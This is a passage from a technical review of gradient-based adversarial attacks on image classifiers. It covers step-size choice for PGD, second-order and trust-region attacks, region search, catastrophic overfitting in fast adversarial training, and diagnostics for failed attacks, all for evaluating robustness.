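Other papers, such as *RAID* (2025), tune the attack for each budget. *RAID* tests detectors that tell AI-generated pictures from real ones. It tried 10, 20 and 30 steps with step sizes of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 of the brightness range, and ran each combination from three random starts on 1,000 pictures. Even 10 steps of 0.01 add up to more than three times a budget of 8/255. The attacks do not use the gradients of the detectors they target, so the step size that works best for them may not be the best for attacking a network directly.

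### A worked choice for a budget of 8/255

Suppose an attack on an ordinarily trained ResNet has a budget of 8 levels, and a ladder has shown that steps of up to 2 levels are reliable. The table applies the reach conditions to several step sizes. The last column shows how many wrong steps a pixel can take in a 40-step attack and still cross its whole range.

| Step (levels) | Steps needed from the clean image | Steps needed from any random start | Wrong steps allowed out of 40 |
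|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 19 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 32 | 64 | Too little travel |

A step of 1 level is a good first choice. It lies between $\epsilon/10$ and $\epsilon/4$, the fixed steps that did well in the sweeps, and is half the limit from the ladder. With 40 steps of this size, the attack can recover from many steps in the wrong direction. It should run once from the clean image and five times from random points, keeping the best image of each run. That takes at most 240 gradients per image, and far fewer if the attack stops as soon as it succeeds. A 100-step run of Auto-PGD with a logit-based loss provides a comparison. An image counts as correctly classified only if every run fails on it.

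The accuracy should be close to zero. Iterative attacks with this budget succeeded on all or nearly all images against the ordinary ResNets above, so an accuracy of 10% would suggest a fault in the attack. A budget of 8 levels is too large for comparing step sizes on such a network, because every sensible setting succeeds. Budgets of 1 to 3 levels, with the step reduced in proportion, show the differences better.

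Several further checks can reveal a poor choice of settings:

- Double the number of steps without changing their size. If accuracy falls noticeably, the attack had not finished. Auto-PGD has to start again for this check, because its checkpoints depend on the total number of steps.
- Halve the step size and double the number of steps together. Halving the step alone also halves the travel, and the attack may get weaker for the reason that misled Rajhans and Khawarev.
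- Add random starts. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 3 levels, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* reports that PGD left 10.7% accuracy with one start, 9.2% with ten and 8.6% with 100. On a robust MNIST network with a budget of 0.35, the same numbers of starts left 32.1%, 19.3% and 13.8%, so one start was far from enough.
- Try a different attack even if more starts no longer help. The attack that the same paper proposes lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 5.4%.
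- Raise the budget in stages. Accuracy should never rise, as it did for ResNet-101 under FGSM, and it should eventually fall to the level of guessing. With a budget of half the brightness range, an attack can turn every picture into the same plain grey, so no network can do better than give one answer to all of them.
- Add random noise with the same budget. In *RAID*, noise reduced the detectors' performance by 9.8 to 15.9%, and the attack by 64.8 to 86.8%. An attack that does little better than noise is not getting useful directions from the gradient.
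- Try one run with steps of $2\epsilon$. If it beats the shorter steps by a wide margin, the gradient itself is the likely problem, and still smaller steps will not solve it.

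## Using curvature and information about neighbouring linear regions

An attack that keeps overshooting can take shorter steps or use some computation to predict how the gradient will change. Tao and colleagues recommend using second-order derivatives where a network's output fluctuates strongly over a short distance. Taken literally, this advice doesn't work for a standard VGG or ResNet, because the second derivatives of the logits are zero. Comparing the gradients at two images works better, and some attacks use information about the surrounding linear regions in other ways. A simpler alternative to all of these methods is to use the same computing time for more steps.

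### The quadratic forecast

The first-order prediction assumes that the slope along a step $d$ stays constant. The quadratic forecast lets it change at a steady rate:

$$F(x+d)\;\approx\;F(x)+g\cdot d+\tfrac12\,d^{\top}Hd ,$$

where $g$ is the gradient at $x$ and $H$ is the Hessian. The slope along the step starts at $g\cdot d$ and ends at $g\cdot d+d^{\top}Hd$, so its average includes half of the change.

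In the ladder table for the imaginary network, a step of $h$ levels changes the average logit by $-0.4h+0.06h^2$, where the first term is the first-order prediction and the second is the quadratic correction. The sum is lowest at 3.3 levels, where the logit falls by 0.67. The first-order prediction alone keeps falling as the step grows.

Newton's method uses the Hessian to choose both the direction and the length of its step. The step, $d=-H^{-1}g$, leads to the lowest point of the forecast if the forecast curves upward in every direction. For 150,528 pixel values, the Hessian has about 23 billion entries, so attacks work with products of the form $Hv$ instead. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* that computing one such product takes about as long as computing one gradient.

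Newton's step can be far too long where the curvature is small, and it can lead uphill where the curvature is negative. Trust-region methods therefore limit the step to a radius within which the forecast has been accurate. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks*, built an attack that repeats three operations:

1. Find the step within the radius that has the largest forecast fall in the true class's lead over a chosen competitor.
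2. Take the step, and divide the actual change in the lead by the forecast change.
3. Enlarge the radius if this ratio is above 0.9, and shrink it if the ratio is below 0.5.

The ratio is the same as $r(h)$ in the ladder, but the attack measures it at every step. In the imaginary network, with a first-order forecast, the radius would grow while it was below 0.7 levels and shrink once it exceeded 3.3. Auto-PGD also shortens its steps automatically, but it checks only whether the loss rose, not how accurate the forecast was.

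### A logit has no curvature between kinks

A logit is exactly linear inside each region, so its second derivatives are zero there and its quadratic prediction is the same as its first-order one, however close the next kink is. On a kink, the second derivatives don't exist. In the earlier example $F(x)=2-\operatorname{ReLU}(x)+3\operatorname{ReLU}(x-1)$, the second derivative is 0 at both $x=0.5$ and $x=0.999$, although the slope changes from −1 to 2 at $x=1$.

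The same is true with max-pooling. The local response normalization in the original AlexNet adds a little curvature inside each region, but that curvature doesn't help predict the next kink either.

Yao and colleagues therefore left out the Hessian when they attacked ReLU networks and kept only the rule for the radius. The table shows the Euclidean length of the changes that fooled three ImageNet networks, as a percentage of the image's length. Each cell gives the average, then the worst case. They compared their attack with DeepFool, which treats the network as linear, moves to the nearest predicted class boundary and repeats this until the answer changes.

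| Network | DeepFool | Fixed radius | Adaptive radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.20 / 4.1 | 0.17 / 2.5 | 0.18 / 3.3 |
| VGG-16 | 0.14 / 4.4 | 0.12 / 1.2 | 0.12 / 3.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.17 / 3.0 | 0.13 / 1.5 | 0.14 / 2.3 |

Limiting the radius gave smaller changes than DeepFool on all three networks. A small fixed radius, which Yao and colleagues tuned by hand, did at least as well as the adaptive one, and much better in the worst cases. The adaptive rule's main advantage is that it needs no tuning.

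### The curvature that softmax adds

The cross-entropy loss does have second derivatives on a ReLU network, because the softmax is curved. Let $D$ be the matrix of slopes of all the logits at $x$, and $p$ the list of class probabilities. Singla and colleagues give the Hessian of the loss in closed form:

$$H=D^{\top}\big(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)D .$$

A step $d$ changes the logits by $Dd$, and $d^{\top}Hd$ is the variance of these changes, with each class weighted by its probability. If all the logits rise by the same amount, the variance is zero and the loss stays the same.

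With two classes, the variance is $p(1-p)$ times the square of the change in the lead, where $p$ is the probability of the true class. The correction helps when the network is unsure and fails when it is confident. In both rows of this table, the logits change exactly as their gradients predict:

| Lead before the step | Lead after | First-order rise in loss | Quadratic forecast | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
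| 1 | −1 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 10 | −2 | 0.0005 | 0.0038 | 2.13 |

The second row is the earlier example of a saturated softmax, where the slope and the curvature are both almost zero. *DLCFT* (2022), a paper on training networks for a series of tasks, shows that for any number of classes, every second derivative of the loss with respect to the logits tends to zero as the softmax saturates.

A variance is never negative, so the quadratic term can only increase the predicted rise in the loss. It therefore can't be used to identify a misleading step. On a ReLU network, such a step has to come from kinks.

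The Hessian often adds little to the choice of direction either. With two classes, the loss has curvature only along the gradient of the lead, and the loss gradient lies along the same line, so the best step within a given radius is the same with or without the quadratic term. Singla and colleagues prove a similar result for many classes when the network is confident and the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they compared first-order and second-order maps of the pixels that mattered most to a ResNet-50's loss. The maps were nearly the same at high confidence and differed clearly at low confidence.

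Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) also prove in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* that the loss of a ReLU network has no negative curvature at almost every image. They conclude that finding an adversarial example is a saddle-free problem almost everywhere. The problem is still not easy, because the loss can bend downward at the kinks between linear regions. It can therefore have many separate peaks along these boundaries, even though it never curves downward inside a region.

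In the same paper, they used the Hessian to adjust the attack direction on an ordinarily trained MNIST network. The Hessian-based sign attack left 82.0% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for FGSM. Attacks with a Euclidean limit left 33.2% with the Hessian and 14.3% without it. One likely reason the Hessian weakened the attacks is that Newton's method divides by the curvature. This helps to find a minimum, but to raise a loss that curves upward, an attack should move furthest in the directions where the curvature is greatest. The evidence is weak, though, because a ten-step version of FGSM also did worse than the single step, which suggests that the settings were poor.

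### Curvature from two gradients

An attack can detect kinks by measuring the gradient at two images a finite distance apart. For a direction $v$ of length 1 and a distance $h$, the finite difference

$$\frac{\nabla F(x+hv)-\nabla F(x)}{h}$$

approximates $Hv$ for a smooth function. For a network that is linear within each region, it equals the sum of all the jumps in the gradient between the two images, divided by $h$.

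In the two-ReLU example, at $x=0.5$, $F$ is 1.5, the slope is −1, and the kink is 0.5 away. The table shows the estimated curvature for four distances and the step Newton's method would take with each estimate.

| $h$ | Slope at $0.5+h$ | Estimated curvature | Newton step | $F$ after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1 | 0 | Undefined | – |
| 0.75 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
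| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With $h=0.25$, the second gradient is taken before the kink, so the estimate is zero, like the exact Hessian. Any $h$ between 0.5 and 2.25 gives a step that lowers $F$, and $h=1.5$ happens to give the exact minimum. With $h=3$, the estimate divides the jump in slope by too large a distance, and the step overshoots. The finite difference shows that the slope changes somewhere within $h$, but not where.

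The right $h$ is therefore close to the attack's step length. Shrinking it further would make the estimate more accurate for a smooth function, but not for a network with kinks. If the gradient jumps randomly at many kinks, the total jump grows with the square root of $h$, so the estimated curvature is proportional to $1/\sqrt h$. The estimate rises as $h$ shrinks, then drops to zero once the segment crosses no kinks.

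In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) chose a finite $h$ for this reason. They found that the loss gradient of an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had an average cosine of 0.43 with the direction of greatest curvature, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. An attack that follows the gradient therefore tends to move where the gradient changes fastest.

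They also turned the finite difference into a training penalty, CURE, which adds

$$\big|\nabla J(x+hz)-\nabla J(x)\big|^2$$

to the loss $J$, with $z$ pointing along the sign of the gradient. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, the ResNet kept 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8 levels. The original network kept 0%, and one with adversarial training 43.7%. CURE needs two backward passes per update, while they estimate that strong adversarial training needs around ten. More steps did not reveal a hidden weakness: on a wide ResNet, accuracy was 41.4% after 20 PGD steps and 41.1% after 100.

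Their setting of $h=1.5$ is harder to interpret. They give pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255, where a Euclidean distance of 1.5 would move each of the 3,072 values by only 0.03 levels. If the scale were instead 0 to 1, the same distance would move each value by the equivalent of about 7 of those levels, which fits their aim of measuring larger-scale changes much better.

### L-BFGS and momentum

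Iterative attacks already compute gradients at different images, so they can estimate curvature without extra gradients. Quasi-Newton methods do this by storing each move $s$ and the resulting change $y$ in the gradient, then building an approximate Hessian $B$ that satisfies $Bs=y$. L-BFGS, the best-known version for large problems, keeps only the last few $(s, y)$ pairs. On a ReLU network's logits, every non-zero $y$ comes from kinks the attack has just crossed.

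The earlier ravine, $F(u,v)=10|u-v|-(u+v)$, shows how curvature information helps. Sign steps of 0.1 alternate between $(0.2,\,0.1)$ and $(0.1,\,0.2)$, and $F$ stays at 0.7. The step from the first point to the second is $(-0.1,\,0.1)$ and changes the gradient by $(-20,\,20)$, which implies a curvature of 200 across the ravine. From $(0.1,\,0.2)$, an L-BFGS step based on this one step and gradient change goes to $(0.155,\,0.155)$, which is on the floor of the ravine and slightly further along it, with $F=-0.31$.

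In 2014, Szegedy and co-authors used L-BFGS in the first attack on deep networks of this kind. *TEAM* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as effective but says it needs a lot of computation, because it also searches along a line for a suitable result. In *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018), Croce and Hein compared the changes it found with the smallest possible ones, which they could calculate for two tiny MNIST networks. On the network with one hidden layer, the changes from L-BFGS were on average 27% longer than necessary, and those from Carlini and Wagner's attack were 3% longer. On the one with two hidden layers, the figures were 2% for L-BFGS and 7% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Estimating curvature, as L-BFGS does, therefore gave no consistent advantage over Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses ordinary gradients to minimize the size of the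 change plus a penalty for failing to fool the network.

Momentum uses past gradients more simply. In the version that Qian and colleagues describe, the attack multiplies its running total of past gradients by a decay factor $\mu$, adds the new gradient divided by the sum of its absolute slopes, and takes a sign step using the new total. In the ravine, once the gradients have alternated for a while, any $\mu$ above 9/11, or about 0.82, moves both pixels in the right direction. Momentum doesn't estimate the curvature or the distance to a kink, but it adds almost no computation.

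### Second-order attacks at equal cost

The clearest test of exact second derivatives comes from Yao and colleagues' trust-region attack. To have any curvature to work with, they replaced the ReLUs in an AlexNet for CIFAR-10 with Swish, a smooth function that multiplies its input by a sigmoid of that input. Both versions of the attack used a fixed radius of 1. The table gives the network's accuracy in percent, which was 76.6% without an attack:

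| Iterations | First-order attack | Second-order attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.51 | 50.96 |
| 2 | 28.17 | 26.97 |
| 3 | 12.45 | 10.73 |
| 4 | 5.53 | 4.11 |
| 5 | 2.61 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

After the same number of iterations, the second-order attack always does better than the first-order attack, by at most 1.7 percentage points. But each second-order iteration needs at least one Hessian-vector product in addition to the gradient, and usually several, because the attack solves its quadratic problem iteratively. Running one more first-order iteration always lowered accuracy more than adding the Hessian did. For example, the second-order attack left 10.73% accuracy after three iterations, while the first-order attack left 5.53% after four. The same holds for the other test network, which was fully connected.

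This comparison favours the first-order attack in one respect. Each iteration can move the image by another radius, so an attack with more iterations can make a larger total change. A fair test would give both attacks the same amount of computation, measured in gradient evaluations, and the same limit on the total change to the image.

*TEAM* reports larger gains for a second-order attack, but doesn't compare attacks using equal amounts of computation. The attack's success rate was 3.8% higher than that of Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST, with an average Euclidean change of 1.84 instead of 2.21. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.8% higher, with an average change of 0.70 instead of 0.75. To save time, Qian and colleagues replace the Hessian with a Gauss-Newton approximation, which squares a loss based on the network's output and builds the curvature from first derivatives alone. On a ReLU network,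 these derivatives all come from the current region, so they give no information about the next kink. Any advantage must therefore come from the choice of loss and the way the attack solves the resulting problem.

### Smoothing the slope of ReLU

A different approach is to make the gradient itself include units that are about to switch. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, leave ReLU in place when the network computes its answer, but replace its slope during backpropagation with

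$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10z}},$$

where $z$ is the input to the ReLU. This is the slope of a smooth approximation to ReLU called parametric softplus. A unit at $z=-0.05$ is off, so its true slope is 0, but the smooth slope is 0.38. At $z=0.5$ the smooth slope is 0.99, almost the same as the true one.

In the two-ReLU example, the true slope at $x=0.9$ is −1, but the smoothed slope is −0.19 because the second ReLU is close to switching on. The smoothed slope reaches zero at $x=0.93$, so an attack that used it would slow down and stop near the minimum at $x=1$ instead of jumping back and forth across it. At $x=0.5$, however, the smoothed slope is −0.97, so close to the true slope that a step of 1 from there would still overshoot.

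The method improved single-step attacks on ResNet-50 without needing additional gradients. With a budget of 4 levels on ImageNet, it lowered accuracy under attack from 16.9% to 12.9% for an ordinary network and from 48.7% to 48.0% for an adversarially trained one.

Xie and colleagues were mainly interested in adversarial training, which uses gradients both to attack the training images and to update the weights. They trained ResNet-50 against a single-step attack and tested it with 200 steps of PGD:

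| Use of a smooth function in training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Slope, for the attack only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Slope, for weight updates only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Slope, for both | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| SiLU in place of ReLU throughout | 69.7% | 42.3% |

(SiLU is another name for the basic form of Swish.) Training the ReLU network with a two-step attack doubled the attack's computation but raised accuracy under PGD by only 0.6 points. The smoothed slope raised it by 1.5 points with no extra computation. In this setting a better gradient improved accuracy more than a second step did, but this is only weak evidence about attacks with 40 or 100 steps, which compute many more gradients.

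Replacing ReLU throughout also changes the network's output, so someone testing an existing network can replace it only in the backward pass. Designers can make the full change, and in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) looked for the best amount of smoothing. They varied how sharply the activation function bends, measured by its largest second derivative, and trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three kinds of adversarial training. Robustness under AutoAttack was highest when this value was between 4 and 10.

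Earlier results don't fit this range well. The largest second derivative is 2.5 for parametric softplus with Xie and colleagues' setting and 0.5 for SiLU, yet SiLU gave the more robust network on ImageNet. Yu and colleagues also trained each configuration only once. Their explanation relies on the Hessian with respect to the weights, which describes the curvature of the training loss, so it doesn't show how fast the gradient with respect to the pixels changes. A smooth activation gives the logits non-zero second derivatives, but the quadratic forecast is still accurate only for steps that are short compared with the width of each bend.

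### Attacks that look into other regions

Yu and Gao's attack gives each ReLU an extra variable between 0 and 1 that represents whether it is on. The gradient with respect to this variable shows whether switching the unit would help the attack, even if the unit is off. A penalty then moves the image toward a region where the units really are in the desired states. The penalty's weight changes during the attack because the states that would help most may not be possible for any nearby image.

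On ordinarily trained networks, this attack did about as well as PGD run until it stopped improving. It did much better on an adversarially trained MNIST network, fooling it on 27.9% of images, compared with 4.9% for PGD. Each iteration took 17 times as long as PGD's on MNIST, 13 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 6 times as long on ImageNet. The ImageNet version added variables only for the last layer, so it did not account for most of that network's kinks.

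Croce and Hein's 2018 attack doesn't follow a gradient at all. It uses the fact that finding the smallest Euclidean change that fools the network is a convex problem within one linear region, and a computer can solve it exactly. The attack works as follows:

1. Start from an image that fools the network, such as the result of DeepFool.
2. Pick random points near the best results so far and work out the linear formula and the boundaries of the region around each one.
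3. Solve for the smallest successful change in each of these regions, and keep it if it improves on the best result.
4. Repeat with a narrower search.

Croce and Hein tested their attack on 18 fully connected networks with 1, 5 or 10 hidden layers, trained on three datasets with and without adversarial training. On 16 of them, Carlini and Wagner's attack produced changes that were longer by an average of 1.3% to 9%. On the other two, its changes were slightly shorter on average. Croce and Hein count one of these two as a success because Carlini and Wagner's attack failed on 12% of the images, so they report an advantage in 17 of 18 experiments.

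Croce, Rauber and Hein later extended the search over linear regions to convolutional networks with skip connections and max-pooling. The search outperformed PGD by the most on an MNIST network that was trained to resist changes with a limit on each pixel, but tested with a limit of 2 on the Euclidean length of the change. PGD left 53.6% accuracy even with 10,000 restarts, while the region search left 3.2%. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet with 2.9 million units, the two attacks never differed by more than 3 points on 100 images.

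A few hundred regions are enough, even though the nearest boundary is usually extremely close, because a region can be very thin in one direction and long in others. Croce and colleagues found single regions in their traffic-sign networks that contained visibly different pictures.

A network's designer can also make the linear regions larger. In 2019, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed training that moves ReLU inputs away from their thresholds, relative to the length of their gradients. This increases the distance to the nearest boundary. The network's gradient is then exact over a longer distance, but it can still jump by a large amount at the boundaries.

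### When the extra cost is worth it

Small steps already take curvature into account. *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (2022) derives the total change after $m$ small gradient steps of size $\alpha$ on a loss whose Hessian stays roughly constant:

$$\delta\approx\alpha\big[I+(I+\alpha H)+\dots+(I+\alpha H)^{m-1}\big]g .$$

With $T=m\alpha$ and many steps, the first two terms are $Tg+\tfrac12T^2Hg$. The second term corrects for curvature, although the attack never computes a Hessian. Each new gradient also includes the effect of every kink crossed so far, which the Hessian at the starting image does not capture.

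A step with one Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as two ordinary steps. For an ordinarily trained AlexNet, VGG or ResNet, the two ordinary steps are the better choice, because iterative attacks already fool such networks on nearly every image at common budgets. Momentum and a record of how the gradient changes are still worth including, since they require no extra gradient computations.

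The smoothed slope is most useful when an attack can take only one or two steps, for example during training or on a very large set of images. In a longer attack, it can replace the true slope in a few runs, but other runs should keep the true slope for comparison, because an attack that follows the smoothed slope can stop short of the true minimum.

Exact second derivatives are worth testing on networks with smooth activations if the steps are short enough for the quadratic forecast to be more accurate than the first-order one. Running the ladder before the attack shows whether they are. If so, the test should compare 50 steps, each with one Hessian-vector product, against 100 ordinary steps, using the same starting images and budget.

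Searching over regions makes sense when PGD and Auto-PGD stop improving on a network that appears robust, especially if its training used a different perturbation limit from the test, but it is far too slow for routine use. For 500 CIFAR-10 images and a fairly small convolutional network, Croce and colleagues' attack took 150 hours on one graphics processor, or 18 minutes per image. PGD with 10,000 restarts took 18 hours for a single perturbation limit, and DeepFool took less than a minute. At 18 minutes per image, searching over regions for 100 images on which the faster attacks failed would take about 30 hours.

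## When smaller steps are not enough

Some gradient attacks fail for reasons that more steps and shorter steps do not fix. The remedy depends on the cause:

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training against a one-step attack | FGSM accuracy is far above PGD accuracy, or goes up and down with the budget | Many small steps |
| Vanishing or unstable gradients | Many slopes are exactly zero, and changing the step size changes nothing | Better numerics or a different loss |
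| Poor local optima | The loss has levelled off, but at different values from different starts | Random starts, other target classes or another loss |
| Jumps in the output | The prediction error does not shrink with the step | Softened switches, or averages over nearby images |

Training against a one-step attack is the exception in this list, because smaller steps do make the attack succeed. A tester who runs only FGSM will miss this vulnerability.

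### Networks that withstand only one long step

Training on FGSM images takes much less compute than training on PGD images, but it can collapse, as it did in the ResNets of Andriushchenko and Flammarion. Accuracy under PGD drops to 0%, even on the training images, while the network still classifies FGSM images correctly. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this collapse catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*.

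Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse in an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In a second run with frequent checkpoints, the steep part of the fall took only 75 batches. Accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80% during the collapse, and neither clean nor FGSM accuracy revealed it.

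A function of one variable shows how a network can withstand a long step and fail against short ones. Suppose that after a move of $h$ levels along the FGSM direction, the true class leads by

$$m(h)=\frac{(h-3)^2}{4}-1 .$$

The clean image has a lead of 1.25 and a slope of −1.5, so the gradient predicts a lead of −10.75 at 8 levels. The actual lead there is 5.25, so the network is more confident about the FGSM image than about the original. But the network is wrong between 1 and 5 levels, and an attack with steps of 1 level descends to $h=3$, where the lead is −1.

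FGSM training encourages this shape because all its altered images lie at the same distance from their originals. The network can lower its training loss by raising the lead at that distance alone. *SORA* (ICML 2026) calls this epsilon overfitting. It reports that, for a collapsed network trained with a budget of 8/255, accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at a budget of 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. When the images were moved in the opposite direction, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255.

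Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, describe the same geometry. After the collapse, a new decision boundary lies along the direction of the FGSM perturbation, and small perturbations work better than large ones. They also trained networks against a one-step version of DeepFool. When these networks collapsed, no new boundary appeared, but the attack's perturbations became too small to be effective. Running FGSM at several budgets can therefore help detect the first kind of collapse, but PGD is the safer test for both.

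PGD still needs enough steps. Pan also ran a weaker attack with three steps of 2 levels each, and accuracy under it rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the network. Three such steps cover only 6 of the 8 levels, but that is probably not the whole explanation, since the network in *SORA* was easy to fool at 2 levels. Pan attributes the result to gradient masking, in which short attacks stall in flat regions and longer ones get through. Wong and colleagues recommend running PGD on a small batch of training images during training, and stopping training when accuracy drops.

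### Signs before the collapse, and steps that adapt

The loss gradient starts to change before PGD accuracy falls. *SORA* tracks this with a measure called PertAlign, the cosine similarity between the loss gradients at the start and the end of the training attack's single step. Training already computes the first gradient to build the attack. The second takes little extra computation, since the backward pass that updates the weights can be extended to the pixels.

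In one FGSM training run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to drop at batch 3,775, and the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated at around batch 3,825. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's gradient alignment began to drop at the same time as PertAlign but takes more computation. Pan measured another cosine, between the training attack's direction and PGD's, which fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. Both warning periods are too short for a check made once per epoch.

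Some individual training images also give warning of the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls images "abnormal adversarial examples" when the attack step lowered their loss instead of raising it. Such steps are misleading in the strict sense. A few of these examples appear before the collapse, and the thesis adds a training penalty to suppress them. In the run that *SORA* tracked, however, their share of each batch reacted later than PertAlign did.

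The training method that *SORA* proposes uses the gradient at the end of the step to choose the length of later steps. It relies on $q$, the fraction of the original slope that remains at the end of a sign step. If the slope changes at a constant rate and falls to a fraction $q$ after a step of $\alpha$, it reaches zero after a step of $\alpha/(1-q)$, which is where the loss peaks. The method therefore sets

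$$\alpha^*=\min\Big(\alpha_{\max},\ \frac{\alpha_0}{1-q}\Big),$$

with $\alpha_0=0.02$, or about 5 brightness levels, and $\alpha_{\max}=2\epsilon$. When $q$ is 1 or more, it uses $\alpha_{\max}$. For a budget of 8 levels, a $q$ of 0.5 gives a step of about 10 levels, and a $q$ of −1 gives about 2.5. Strictly, the numerator should be the length of the step that produced $q$, so the fixed $\alpha_0$ makes this a rule of thumb.

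The method averages $q$ over recent batches and applies the result to the next batch. It then draws a separate random step between 0 and $\alpha^*$ for each pixel value, so the training images no longer lie at one fixed distance from the originals.

The gain depends on the dataset. On PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.42% after FGSM training, 1.9% after training with either of two other one-step methods, and 35.54% after training with SORA. Removing SORA's adaptive step lowered its accuracy on this dataset under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%. On CIFAR-10, the rule set the step to its maximum for nearly all of training, so the curvature estimate made little difference.

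### Gradients that vanish in the computer

If the computed gradient is exactly zero, as on the saturated ResNet-110 mentioned earlier, a sign step leaves the image unchanged whatever its length.

The computed gradient can be zero even where the true gradient is not. The sigmoid function $s=1/(1+e^{-z})$ has a slope of $s(1-s)$, which is about two billionths at $z=20$. The small size alone would not hinder a sign attack, which uses only the slope's sign. But in 32-bit arithmetic $s$ rounds to exactly 1, so the computed slope is 0 and its sign is lost.

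Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, traced an apparent defence to this effect. Other researchers had proposed protecting networks by pushing their hidden units far into the flat parts of their activation functions. Brendel and Bethge trained small fully connected networks this way. In the network with sigmoid units, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and the rest were about $10^{16}$ times smaller than in an ordinary network. The entire gradient was zero for 97.9% of the images, so FGSM left them unchanged.

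To recover the gradient, they multiplied the input of each sigmoid by a small number. With a factor of 0.1, for example, $z=20$ becomes $z=2$, where the slope is easy to compute. They used this gradient to build the attack and then tested the altered images on the original network. In the ReLU network the saturation was in the softmax, so they scaled down the last layer's output instead. The table gives the percentage of images each saturated network classified correctly:

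| Network | Clean images | FGSM, original gradient | FGSM, stabilized gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2 | 96.6 | 1.7 |
| ReLU | 98.1 | 98.0 | 8.4 |

Both attacks took a single step of the same kind, so the whole difference comes from the gradient.

Long chains of exponentials and logarithms can cause similar trouble. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen published defences and weakened all of them. One defence combined several networks by applying a sigmoid, a logarithm and a softmax to their outputs, and the cross-entropy loss then added another logarithm. In the published results, accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of half the brightness range. This was a clear warning that the attack was failing, because accuracy at that budget should have fallen to the level of guessing.

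Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and had the attack optimize a gap between logits. Accuracy at a budget of 0.031, about 8 levels, fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. It fell below 5% once they targeted each wrong class in turn, repeated every attack from five random starts and counted a success at any step.

Rescaling is not always enough. In another of the thirteen defences, the largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the logits by a large constant reduced accuracy only from 24% to 18%. This network assigns each image to the class whose fixed target vector is closest to the image's features. When Tramèr and colleagues used the distance to each wrong class's target as the loss, accuracy dropped below 0.5%.

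*Indicators of Attack Failure* proposes two automatic checks to run before the attack. One flags an image if its gradient has zero length or if computing the gradient returns an error. The other draws 100 random images within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 from the original and flags the original if the loss changes by 10% or more on average. A gradient that is zero except for a few tiny entries would pass the first check, so counting the exact zeros is also useful.

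### Why random starts help

An attack with a good gradient and short steps can still end in a shallow valley. In the earlier example with three ReLUs, short steps from 0.5 settle near $x=1$, although the best point within the budget of 2 is $x=2.5$. A random start between −1.5 and 2.5 has a 25% chance of landing above 1.5, where the slope leads to the best point. With ten random starts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%.

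If each start succeeds with probability $p$, then $N$ independent starts all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. But $p$ varies widely between images. On the robust MNIST network mentioned earlier, one start of PGD fooled about 68% of the images. If every image had that chance, ten starts would have fooled almost all of them, but 19.3% still weren't fooled. Those images had a much smaller chance per start, and for some of them it may have been zero.

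Tramèr and colleagues note that repeating an attack from different starting points often lowers accuracy by 10% or more. But more starts cannot replace steps. The published tests of a defence that combined several networks had used ten steps of $\epsilon/10$, and BIM had been more effective than PGD. Tramèr and colleagues took BIM's advantage as a sign that neither attack had converged.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* gives a numerical test for convergence. The test tracks the best loss so far and counts an attack as unfinished if the last ten steps contributed at least 1% of the total improvement. If an attack has finished and still fails, the next test is to remove the perturbation budget. Some picture of another class is then always within reach, so failure means the attack is stuck. The paper recommends switching to a different loss, though it notes that finding one is hard to automate.

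### A jump leaves no trace in the slope

AlexNet, VGG and ResNet are continuous, but some other networks are not. A function with one jump is enough to show what changes:

$$F(x)=1-x+2\,[x>0.5].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The slope is −1 on both sides of $x=0.5$, and it would still be −1 if the jump were a thousand times larger or absent.

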